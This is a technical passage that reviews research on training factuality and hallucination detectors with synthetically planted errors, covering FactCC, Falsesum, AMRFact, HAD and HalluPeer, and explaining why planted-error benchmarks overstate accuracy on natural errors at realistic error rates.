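Kryściński and colleagues read the examples that FactCC misclassified and found that most involved commonsense mistakes by summarisation models. People spot these mistakes easily, but rules that produce them are hard to write.

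To test for poor coverage, a developer can sort natural errors by whether any of the rules could have produced them and compare the detector's recall on the two groups. FactCC's results on errors written by crowd workers are partly consistent with poor coverage, since FactCC did somewhat better than chance on wrong names and no better than chance on wrong verbs. But wrong verbs may simply be harder to detect. A stricter test would train the detector twice, with and without a rule for replacing verbs, and compare its recall on the same natural verb errors.

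### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied how well a classifier trained in one setting works in another. Let S be the synthetic pairs and T the natural ones. For any detector h from a class H, such as all the detectors that one network could become with different weights, they proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

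The terms have the following meanings:

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of synthetic and natural pairs that h labels wrongly.
- ½ d(S, T) measures how different the two settings are. Any two detectors in H disagree on some share of the synthetic pairs and some share of the natural ones. This term is the largest gap between those shares for any two detectors.
- λ is the lowest total error, ε_S plus ε_T, that any single detector in H can achieve.

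A detector's error on natural pairs is at most the sum of its error on synthetic pairs, a penalty for the difference between the two settings, and the error that even the best single detector for both settings would make.

The proof compares h with that best detector, h*. On natural pairs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on natural pairs than on synthetic pairs. On synthetic pairs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

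Poor coverage increases the middle term, ½ d(S, T). Two detectors might agree on every swap and negation while only one of them flags wrongly merged facts. They never disagree on the synthetic pairs, but if 20% of natural pairs contain wrongly merged facts, they disagree on that 20%, so ½ d(S, T) is at least 0.2. The synthetic data can't be used to tell which detector is better. Wrong labels increase λ instead. If the synthetic set labels replacing "trial" with "study" as an error and annotators accept the change, no detector can match both sets of labels.

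Ben-David and colleagues suggest estimating part of the bound, ½ d(S, T), without labels by training a classifier to tell synthetic pairs from natural ones. If the classifier is right for a share a of an equal mix of the two, ½ d(S, T) is generally at least 2a − 1, which is 0.9 at 95% accuracy. For a detector with a 4% error rate on synthetic pairs, the bound would then guarantee, at best, an error rate of no more than 94% plus λ on natural pairs.

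Such a guarantee is useless, but the detector may still work, because the classifier may have told the settings apart by something harmless, such as punctuation. The bound is only an upper limit, and it doesn't identify which errors the detector will miss.

Neural networks make the problem worse because they can represent so many classifiers. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 bounds of this general type and found that none of the original papers had calculated its whole bound. They adapted four for neural networks and tested them on two image tasks. Without a technique that uses part of the training data to tighten them, all four bounds on the error were above 100%. They also point out that λ cannot be estimated without labels from the new setting.

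A developer therefore can't ignore λ just because the settings look alike. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a proof that a classifier can be wrong more than half the time even if the settings are similar and every input has the same correct label in both.

### Good coverage may not be enough

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (December 2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues tested what happens when synthetic errors cover nearly all the natural ones. They tried to teach small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. They trained the models on worked solutions, a fifth of which contained one to four planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to predict the admission and the correction but not the error itself.

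The researchers designed the planted errors by studying the mistakes that such models make. To check coverage for multiplication, they collected 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 planted errors for the step where each natural error occurred. The planted errors included the exact natural error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma 3 and 96.0% for Llama 3.2.

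Even so, the models recognised natural errors much less often than planted ones:

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The natural errors came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. Gemma's result is the clearest evidence that coverage isn't enough, because Wu and colleagues did not report coverage for Sudoku. Training on planted errors also improved final-answer accuracy only a little, by less than five points in multiplication and by about ten points in Sudoku for two of the three models.

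One explanation is that natural errors depend on the context. The program planted errors at random steps, whereas a model goes wrong at steps where it assigns the wrong answer a high probability. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the planted multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones. In a quarter of its failures on natural errors, it repeated the original mistake.

Something similar could happen with factuality. A rule that corrupts numbers might change 340 patients to 350 in any article. A summarisation model is more likely to make this error if the article also gives 350 as the trial's target, and a detector might make the same mistake there. But a detector is usually a different model from the one that wrote the text, so it may not have the same weaknesses. The experiment also concerns correction rather than classification, although recognising an error is close to what a detector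 does.

### Harmless edits labelled as errors

Wrong labels distort both training and testing. Suppose that a synthetic test set has 1,000 faithful pairs and 1,000 edited ones, and that 200 of the edits are harmless. The program labels all 1,000 edited pairs as errors. Compare two imaginary detectors:

| Detector | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flags only real errors | 1,800/2,000 = 90% | 100% |
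| Flags every edit | 100% | 1,800/2,000 = 90% |

A developer who relied on the measured scores would choose the worse detector. This mistake would matter more in practice, because natural summaries and simplifications are full of harmless rewording.

Mislabelled refills also bias training. Suppose the two texts in each of 250 training pairs differ only by a synonym. Of these pairs, 200 are harmless masked-word refills labelled as errors and 50 are paraphrases labelled as faithful. If the detector cannot otherwise tell the two groups apart, it minimises its loss by giving each pair a 200/250 = 80% probability of being an error, when the correct probability is zero.

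Harmless edits labelled as errors do more harm than random label mistakes would. If a fifth of the labels were wrong in every kind of pair, the majority label for each kind would still be right. But many harmless edits replace a word with a synonym, so the detector can learn to treat synonyms as errors, as the Sinhala-to-English detector seems to have done.

One way to test for this problem is to have people label a sample of the edited pairs, then score the detector again on those labels. For *DocNLI*, a training set that includes altered news summaries, Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021) checked 200 of the altered summaries and found none that was true to its article, so the share of harmless edits is probably below 1.5%. They achieved this by making many changes at once, with one program replacing eight words per summary and another replacing five names or other entities. However, heavy editing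 can leave other traces.

### Clues in the output alone

Whether an output is faithful depends on the source. A classifier that sees only the output should therefore do no better than always choosing the most common label, unless the outputs contain clues to the label. Researchers call such a classifier an output-only or hypothesis-only baseline, and its score shows how well a detector can do with those clues alone.

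The best-known results come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To build the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote a new sentence of each type. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the new sentences without the captions. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the more varied MultiNLI dataset (the MNLI data used for comparison with FactCC), it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35% for the most common label.

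The way the workers wrote explains much of this. To contradict a caption, they often negated something, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of a contradiction. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Sentences that followed from the caption tended to be short and general, and 8.8% of them used only words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the other sentences.

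Models that saw both sentences seem to have used these clues too. The best of three models was right on 93.4% of the SNLI examples that the output-only classifier had solved, but on only 72.7% of the rest. Some of the rest may be harder for other reasons, so the clues may not explain the whole gap.

The clues have persisted. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction for an output-only model. Having a language model write the sentences doesn't remove the problem, since output-only classifiers also did well on such data in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked better on another model's than on SNLI, which suggests that different models' sentences contain similar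 clues.

A negation rule can create the same clue on a larger scale. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 faithful sentences contain "not", and that a program makes one corrupted copy of each sentence. It applies the negation rule to a random quarter of the copies, adding "not" to 225 and removing it from 25. Another 75 copies keep the "not" they already had, so 300 corrupted sentences contain the word, compared with 100 faithful ones. A detector could therefore assign a 75% chance of error to any sentence containing "not", without using the source.

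Yin and colleagues tried to make the altered summaries in the first version of their dataset natural, and were surprised to find that an output-only baseline, which sees the summary without its source, still worked. The classifier had learned to recognise altered text rather than unfaithful text. A summary is faithful if its source supports it, whether or not it has been altered.

They therefore added pairs that break the connection between an output and its label. In one constructed version, they paired a source that has 730 patients with an output that also has 730, labelled faithful, and with the original output of 340, labelled erroneous. On the finished test set, the output-only baseline had an F1 of 22.0, barely above the 19.9 of random guessing, while a RoBERTa model that was also given the sources reached 61.2.

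### Near-copies in the simplification data

An output-only baseline cannot detect a clue that depends on comparing the output with the source. The substitution data of Devaraj and colleagues may contain such a clue. Its level 0 pairs are real simplifications, many of which reword the source, whereas its synthetic errors are source sentences with a few words changed. A detector could learn to label lightly edited copies as errors and heavily reworded sentences as faithful.

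Their measurements of edit distance give some idea of how strong this clue might be. They normalised the distance by text length, so 0 means an exact copy. For outputs of Access, one of the simplification models they studied, the averages can be set beside the constructed sentence about Dr Okafor:

| Pair | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|
| Access output, no substitution (level 0) | 0.22 |
| Access output, level 1 substitution | 0.20 |
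| Access output, level 2 substitution | 0.21 |
| Constructed sentence with 340 changed to 730 | 0.03 counting characters, 0.09 counting words |

In Access's outputs, the amount of rewriting barely predicts whether there is a substitution. In the synthetic data, it could be a strong predictor, especially at level 1, where each edit affects only a word or two. Level 2 refills can change up to a fifth of the tokens, about as much as Access does. But they replace words one for one, so the sentence keeps its length and structure, whereas real simplifications often change them.

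The clue is imperfect because outputs of the T5 model on Wikilarge without a substitution had an average distance of only 0.09, and the level 0 training pairs include some T5 outputs. Fine-tuning on annotated pairs may also have corrected the detector's reliance on the clue. Devaraj and colleagues did not test for this shortcut, so its effect on their detector is an inference from how they built the data.

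A developer could easily test for this clue by training a classifier on the edit distance and the two lengths alone. If that classifier separates the synthetic errors from the level 0 pairs but fails on natural errors, the clue exists. To find out whether the detector uses it, the developer could pair each source sentence with an exact copy of itself. These pairs are all faithful, so a detector that often flags them has probably learned to distrust copying.

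The synthetic insertions are also near-copies, and the shortcut could be especially misleading for insertions because natural ones tend to come with more rewriting. Among the human-written Wikilarge simplifications, the average distance was 0.20 for pairs without an insertion and 0.55 for pairs with a level 1 insertion.

FactCC's data can encourage a detector to treat copying as a sign of faithfulness, because a sentence copied exactly from the article is always labelled faithful. *Falsesum* cites later work in which FactCC did well only on easier test sets, where copied summaries tended to be faithful and reworded ones unfaithful. BBC summaries contain little copying, which may be one reason detectors trained on FactCC's edits did no better than guessing on them.

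### Errors that are rarer in use than in training

Even a detector that recognises natural errors well can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that it catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of faithful texts. For 1,000 texts, the results depend on how many contain errors:

| Texts with errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (half) | 450 | 50 | 450/500 = 90% |
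| 50 (one in twenty) | 45 | 95 | 45/140 = 32% |

Precision is πr/(πr + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of texts with errors, r is recall and f is the share of faithful texts the detector wrongly flags. Level 2 substitutions occur in about 0.9% of Wikilarge pairs. At that rate, the same detector's precision would be under 8%.

Bayes' rule gives a correction for the inflated odds that a detector learns from balanced training data:

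corrected odds = predicted odds × [π_use/(1 − π_use)] / [π_train/(1 − π_train)]

If half of the training texts but only one in twenty of the texts in use have errors, correcting for the difference divides the predicted odds of an error by 19. A predicted probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 9 to 19, or 32%. To flag only texts that are more likely wrong than right, the developer would have to raise the threshold from 50% to 95%.

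The formula assumes that errors look the same in both settings, that faithful texts do too, and that only their proportions differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) lists this assumption, known as label shift, among the common ones in the field. Synthetic errors violate it if they omit some kinds of error or carry clues that natural errors lack. For example, if a detector has never seen wrongly merged facts, it may give a text that contains them only a 5% probability of being wrong. The correction lowers this to 0.3%, which makes the error even less likely to be flagged.

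Some methods train a network so that its internal vectors have the same distribution for training texts and for the texts it sees in use. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that this can raise the detector's error rate in use if the share of texts containing errors differs between the two settings. For example, a detector that is perfect on balanced training data flags half of it. If the vectors in use have the same distribution, it flags half of those texts too. When only 5% of them contain errors, at least 45% of all the texts are false alarms.

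To test the effect of error frequency alone, a developer can keep the natural errors fixed and add faithful texts of the same kind until the proportions are realistic. Recall and the false-alarm rate should stay about the same, while precision should fall as the formula predicts. In the realistic test set that He and colleagues used for the bug detector, 336 programs had a real bug and 61,539 did not. The detector caught about 119 of the bugs and wrongly flagged about 3,350 correct programs. Those false alarms were only 5% of the correct programs, but they reduced precision to 3%.

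They also tried a second round of training with realistic proportions, using either planted or real bugs:

| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced planted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% |
| Then planted bugs at a realistic frequency | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| Then real bugs at a realistic frequency | 64.8% | 13.7% |

Training on planted bugs at a realistic frequency made the detector raise far fewer false alarms, but it also missed most of the bugs it had caught before. Replacing the planted bugs with real ones roughly doubled precision and recall, although the detector still found only about one bug in seven.

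## Making synthetic errors more like real ones

Fixed rules miss whole kinds of error, label harmless edits as errors and leave clues that reveal the label, so researchers have tried using a model to write the errors instead. Because a model is less predictable than a rule, several projects added a filter to discard failed edits.

### Generators trained on correct summaries

Because unfaithful summaries are scarce, *Falsesum* trains its generator only on correct ones. A program extracts short phrases describing what happened, who did it, to whom, when and where from a news article and from one sentence of its human-written summary. It then blanks out some of these phrases in the summary sentence. The generator, a T5 model, receives the sentence with blanks, a shuffled list of phrases and a code for the type of error, and learns to write the original sentence. When the code is "intrinsic",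 the list includes the missing phrases, so the generator learns to fill the blanks from the list. When the code is "extrinsic", the list omits them, so the generator learns to make up something plausible.

To produce errors, the program removes the correct phrases from the list under both codes, so the generator fills the gaps with the wrong material. In one example, two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges in the correct sentence, but the generator used phrases from elsewhere in the article to write "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". The "extrinsic" code was less reliable. Only 65% of the extrinsic examples the researchers checked had the intended type of error, and they suspect copying was easier for the generator than inventing.

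*NonFactS* (Soleimani, Monz and Worring, 2023) uses a simpler procedure that needs no grammatical analysis. It trains BART to complete half of a summary sentence, given the article and a shuffled set of words, some of which come from the missing half. To produce errors, the program instead draws the whole set from the article and masks the correct summary's words wherever they appear in the article. "The 15 new cardinals will be installed on February 14" became "The new pontiff will be installed on February 14". Neither *NonFactS* nor *Falsesum* filters out sentences with harmless edits. Soleimani and colleagues checked 100 of their generated sentences and found that 85% were unfaithful, about the same share as for *Falsesum*.

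Both papers compare their data with FactCC's edits on the same four sets of human-labelled summaries. Each detector is a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI plus 100,000 synthetic examples:

| Test set | FactCC's edits | *Falsesum* | NonFactS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 73.9% | 83.5% | 86.2% |
| Ranksum | 67.3% | 72.9% | 77.8% |
| QAGS | 73.5% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| SummEval | 60.0% | 65.2% | 72.3% |
| Overall | 69.0% | 74.2% | 77.2% |

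The Ranksum score is the share of articles for which the detector ranks a faithful summary first, and the other scores are balanced accuracies. Most of these summaries come from models trained on CNN/DailyMail, where intrinsic errors are common. This probably explains why removing the intrinsic examples from the *Falsesum* data lowered the overall score by 5.0 points, while removing the extrinsic ones lowered it by only 2.2.

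The *Falsesum* detector's lead was largest on summaries that copy heavily from the article. The detector trained on FactCC's edits labeled most of these summaries faithful and scored close to 50%. *Falsesum*'s unfaithful sentences also reuse phrases from the article, so copying is a less reliable sign of faithfulness in its data.

BBC summaries remained as difficult as before. On a set annotated by Maynez and colleagues, the NonFactS detectors scored 53% to 54% and the *Falsesum* detector scored 51%. A program that only checks whether the names in the summary also occur in the article scored 63%. Making the synthetic errors from BBC articles did not help much. Soleimani and colleagues suspect that many of the BBC summaries count as unfaithful because they are garbled, whereas the NonFactS generator writes only grammatical sentences.

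The generated sentences also contain fewer clues to whether they are correct than FactCC's do, but they still contain some. A RoBERTa model that saw only the summaries could tell correct ones from false ones 82% of the time in FactCC's data and 69% of the time in both Falsesum's and NonFactS's, compared with about 50% for guessing.

A detector can also be trained without human-written summaries. Soleimani and colleagues also started from random article sentences, which they deleted from the article so that the detector could not simply look for a copy. With 100,000 examples and no MNLI data, this version scored 57.8% overall, compared with 75.9% for the version based on summaries. With 400,000 examples, it caught up with the summary-based version. A developer working on a new kind of text could therefore make up for a lack of summaries by using more examples.

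### Editing a graph of the meaning

Both generators choose the error themselves, so a developer cannot ask for a wrong date or a reversed cause. *AMRFact* (2023) gives the developer that control by editing a representation of the sentence's meaning. A parser turns a human-written summary sentence into a graph, in a format called Abstract Meaning Representation, whose nodes stand for events and things and whose edges stand for the relations between them. With ordinary words in place of the technical labels, the graph of the constructed sentence would look like this:

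```
say
  who: Dr Okafor
  what: enrol
    who: the trial
    whom: 340 patients
    when: by March
```

A program changes the graph, and another model turns it back into a sentence. That model writes the whole sentence afresh, so it can adjust the grammar around the change, for example by adding a preposition that a new verb needs. The edits imitate five types of error:

| Error type | Edit | Constructed result |
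|---|---|---|
| Verb | Negate it or use its opposite | "Dr Okafor denied the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March." |
| Entity | Replace a name or number, or exchange doer and recipient | "Dr Lindqvist said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by March." |
| Circumstance | Change a time or place, or make a claim more certain | "Dr Okafor said the trial had enrolled 340 patients by February." |
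| Link between statements | Reverse the order of events or the cause | "The trial moved to Lagos before enrolling 340 patients" for "after enrolling" |
| Outside information | Use words that are not in the article | "Dr Okafor said the trial had enrolled 340 athletes by March." |

FactCC's edits never produce false links between statements.

*AMRFact* then filters the results. Let d be the article, s the original summary sentence and s′ the edited one. The filter keeps s′ only if

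E(s, s′) < τ₁ and B(d, s′) > τ₂

E is the probability that s′ follows from s, as estimated by a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI. B is BARTScore, which measures how likely a BART summarisation model is to generate s′ when given d. The researchers chose the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ by experiment. The first condition removes harmless edits, such as changing "by March" to "by June" in the constructed sentence. The second removes sentences that differ so much from the article that they would be easy to reject.

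The filter still lets some wrong labels through, because E compares the edited sentence with the original sentence, not with the article. A sentence crediting the figure to Dr Lindqvist does not follow from the original, so it would pass the first condition, and probably the second, even if the article supported it.

### How much the filter contributes

*AMRFact* also applies the filter to FactCC's and *Falsesum*'s data. All the detectors use a larger RoBERTa model already trained on MNLI, and the test covers 559 CNN/DailyMail and 558 BBC summaries from BART and models of similar strength. The scores are balanced accuracies:

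| Training data | CNN/DailyMail, unfiltered | CNN/DailyMail, filtered | BBC, unfiltered | BBC, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's edits | 57.6% | 67.9% | 57.2% | 63.8% |
| *Falsesum* | 50.5% | 52.3% | 54.7% | 59.7% |
| *AMRFact* | 63.1% | 72.3% | 57.6% | 64.1% |

On average, filtering out some training examples raised scores by about eight points for both FactCC's data and *AMRFact*'s. Editing graphs instead of words added three points before filtering and just over two after it. The published margins of error are about two to four points, so the graphs' advantage could be partly chance. Most of the improvement over FactCC came from filtering, which developers can do with any kind of corruption.

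Detectors trained on *Falsesum* data scored five points higher than those trained on FactCC's edits in the *Falsesum* paper's tests, but almost five points lower here. The summaries in this test come from stronger models, which make different errors, and the detectors started from a different model. Either change could have reversed the order, so a ranking of training sets on one benchmark may not hold on another.

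*AMRFact* examined 50 summaries that its detector had accepted but human annotators had labeled unfaithful, and attributed 30 of them to labeling mistakes. Another 14 contained information from outside the article, which was true in eight cases. One summary correctly called the rugby player Martyn Williams a former Wales captain, which the article does not mention. The detector may have relied on facts that RoBERTa learned in pretraining instead of checking the article. The paper suggests adding true but unsupported statements to the training errors. None of the corruptions described so far produces such statements on purpose.

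### Errors written by large language models

Researchers can instruct a large language model to write errors instead of training a generator to do it. For FAVA (2024), a language model inserted six types of factual error into correct passages. The detector trained on these passages, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, looks up reference texts, then marks and repairs errors. It checks facts about the world and was not designed to compare a summary with its source.

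In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) cover both faithfulness and world knowledge with 11 types of error, including contradicting the input, adding baseless information and leaving out details that the task requires. They gave GPT-4o a correct output, the definition of one type and three examples, and had it write five faulty versions. They changed the examples from item to item to vary the errors. GPT-4o then checked the results against criteria such as whether the error matched the requested type. The pass rate was 82.3%, which left 90,088 faulty outputs. The rate seems to count source texts rather than individual versions, since 82.3% of 110,000 (11 types times 10,000 texts) is about 90,500.

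The same model wrote and judged the errors. Two annotators who independently checked 1,240 of the constructed examples were stricter, and only 66.37% passed. Many of the failures may have been real errors of the wrong type, so probably well under a third of the edits were harmless. Xu and colleagues corrected what they could and used the results, with an equal number of correct outputs, as a test set.

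On that test, filtering raised macro F1 for recognising the error type only from 75.65 to 76.29, a much smaller gain than in *AMRFact*. GPT-4o may have made fewer harmless edits to filter out. The tests also differ, because *AMRFact* measured the effect on natural errors, while Xu and colleagues used errors of the kind they had trained on.

They also tested their detectors on two sets with natural errors. The general part of the HaluEval benchmark contains ChatGPT's ordinary responses to users, unlike the parts where ChatGPT was told to make mistakes. FaithBench contains recent language models' summaries, chosen because existing detectors disagreed about them.

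| Detector | Planted errors (accuracy) | HaluEval, general (accuracy) | FaithBench (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAD, 14 billion parameters | 89.1% | 79.9% | 51.9% |
| HAD, same size, yes-or-no answers only | 87.8% | 76.6% | 57.7% |
| FAVA | 59.4% | 73.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 63.1% | 81.3% | 56.3% |

HAD beat GPT-4o by 26 points on planted errors but had no lead on natural ones. The HaluEval scores look respectable only because about four fifths of the responses contain no error, so always answering "no error" would score about 80%. On FaithBench, the main HAD model did little better than guessing. GPT-4o did not do much better, so part of the drop is due to the difficulty of the test. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that HAD handles only one faulty passage per text, whereas real outputs often have several.

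MiniCheck (2024) addresses a different weakness with training examples that require the detector to combine facts from more than one sentence. Suppose the claim is "The trial had enrolled 340 patients by March". A language model writes a document that supports it with one sentence that gives 290 patients at the end of January and another that adds 50 in February. The program then removes the second sentence and has the document rewritten without it, which leaves the claim unsupported. Because the claim's wording hasn't changed, it gives no clue to the label, and the detector has to use the document. The trained detector has only 770 million parameters but matched GPT-4's accuracy on human-labelled outputs from several tasks. In most of its unfaithful training examples, the document lacks support for the claim, so the detector gets less training on claims that distort what the document contains.

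### Collecting a model's own mistakes

Researchers can make errors more likely instead of asking a model for them. For PsiloQA (2025), language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and marked the unsupported words. The prompts did not specify what to get wrong, so the mistakes are ones the models produced as plausible answers. The same models wrote the correct answers, so a detector cannot use a particular model's style as a sign of error.

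Withholding the passage still affects the kind of error a model makes. A model that has to guess how many patients Dr Okafor's trial enrolled might answer 200. A model that has the article is more likely to replace the correct figure, 340, with another number from the article, such as the number of volunteers. PsiloQA's method is therefore better at producing extrinsic errors than intrinsic ones. Its labels also depend on GPT-4o's judgement, whereas a program that plants an error can record where it made the change.

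TrueTeacher (2023) has various models summarise articles in the normal way, then uses a large language model to label each summary as factually consistent or not. The errors are as natural as possible, but they become scarcer as the summarisation models improve, and the detector also learns the labelling model's mistakes.

### Genuine errors in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few tests at a natural error rate. Each source is a scientific paper, and the output is a review of it. A review contains an error if it makes a claim about the paper that the paper contradicts or does not support. Opinions about the paper's quality do not count as errors. For example, one reviewer asked why the object-detection threshold was 0.5 when the paper had set it to 0.2.

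They started with human-written reviews for two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and defined 205 detailed error types under nine headings. For each sentence, the language model Qwen3-32B first checked which types could apply, so that a sentence without a number would not be given a number error. It then rewrote the sentence to contain the error, compared the two versions, and discarded the new one if the meaning was the same.

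Two experts found genuine errors in 20 of 1,161 NeurIPS reviews (1.7%) by comparing each review with its paper, without seeing any detector's output. Lin and colleagues then tested a version of Qwen3-32B that they had fine-tuned only on planted errors in ICLR reviews. It flagged all 20 reviews, along with 252 of the 1,141 without an error, a false-positive rate of 22.1%. Its precision was 20/272, or 7.4%, so a reader would have to check about 14 flagged reviews to find one with an error.

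In a separate check, the researchers ran a fine-tuned detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and inspected 200 of the passages it flagged. They confirmed 11 as errors, or 5.5%, which is similar to the earlier figure. Some false alarms came from reviewers who had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

Precision was low mostly because errors were rare. On NeurIPS reviews with planted errors, the same kind of detector had a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of about 13%. If it had done equally well on the 1,161 genuine reviews, it would have caught 17 errors and raised about 148 false alarms, for a precision of about 10%. Even perfectly realistic planted errors would not have solved this problem on their own.

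The perfect recall is also uncertain because there were only 20 errors, and finding all of them is compatible with a true recall as low as about 83%. Qwen2.5-7B, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, found 16 of the 20.

### Traces of the generating model

When a language model plants the errors, a detector may learn to recognise that model's writing. Lin and colleagues tested for this by having two other models, Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3, plant errors in the test reviews. The F1 of the detector trained on Qwen's errors fell by at most two points on Mistral's errors and rose slightly on Llama's, so the detector doesn't depend on features peculiar to Qwen's writing.

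The classifier could still depend on patterns that language models share in their writing, because in all these tests a language model wrote the sentences with errors and people wrote the ones without. The model could also reword some of the correct sentences, just as FactCC's program back-translated faithful examples. People made the 20 genuine errors, so signs of machine writing should not have helped the classifier detect them. But Qwen3-32B had already detected 19 of them before any fine-tuning, so they do not settle the question.

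Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, used models from three families to plant errors in Wikipedia passages, answers to questions and records of AI agents at work. They kept an edited text only if all three models rated it highly. To check fluency, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. It averaged 12.14 for the edited English texts and 11.05 for the clean ones. The Chinese averages were even closer, at 16.74 and 16.67. Similar averages make obvious oddities unlikely, but a trained detector might still find subtler patterns.

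### Small trained detectors and large prompted models

Developers can also skip training and ask a large language model whether an output is faithful. The detectors that Lin and colleagues trained were much better than this approach at finding planted errors. In a test where half of the reviews contained planted errors, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.84 and the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had 0.90. The best prompted model, GPT-5.2, had 0.68, and flagging every review would score 0.67.

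The 1,161 genuine reviews gave a very different result. Precision is calculated from the published counts:

| Detector | Errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
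| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |

Fine-tuning on planted errors cut the false alarms of both Qwen models by a quarter or more and helped both find more of the errors. But Claude Opus 4.7, a large model from Anthropic, raised 84 times fewer false alarms than the best fine-tuned detector. It missed three errors, a difference that could easily be chance with so few cases. Size alone does not explain its success, since GPT-OSS-120B is much larger than the Qwen models and raised more false alarms than the fine-tuned ones. Lin and colleagues did not report how Claude does on planted errors or how GPT-5.2 does on genuine ones, so the two tests cannot be compared model by model.

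Qiu and colleagues also found that gains from training transferred poorly. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of clean and edited texts. The models improved on new examples from the same dataset and on outside Chinese texts, but got worse on outside English texts and agent records. A language model had written the errors in the English texts on request, so the fine-tuned models had trouble even with synthetic errors from another source.

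Among models that Qiu and colleagues prompted but did not train, the advantage of large ones depended on the task. On English passages with planted factual errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 84.9%, GPT-5.4 71.3% and Qwen3-8B 53.8%. The models received no source for these passages, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. Checking an agent's record is closer to a faithfulness task, since the evidence is in the record. On the English records, the same three models scored 72.3%, 72.4% and 66.6%. Across all 14 prompted models, scores on planted errors correlated strongly with scores on natural ones. Planted errors may therefore be a fair way to compare models that have not trained on them, even though they overstate the accuracy of detectors that have.

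A small detector can still save money as a first screen. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B narrowed the 1,161 reviews to 272 that contained all 20 errors. If Claude then read only those 272, or 77% fewer reviews, and gave the same verdicts as before, it would find the same 17 errors with at most three false alarms.
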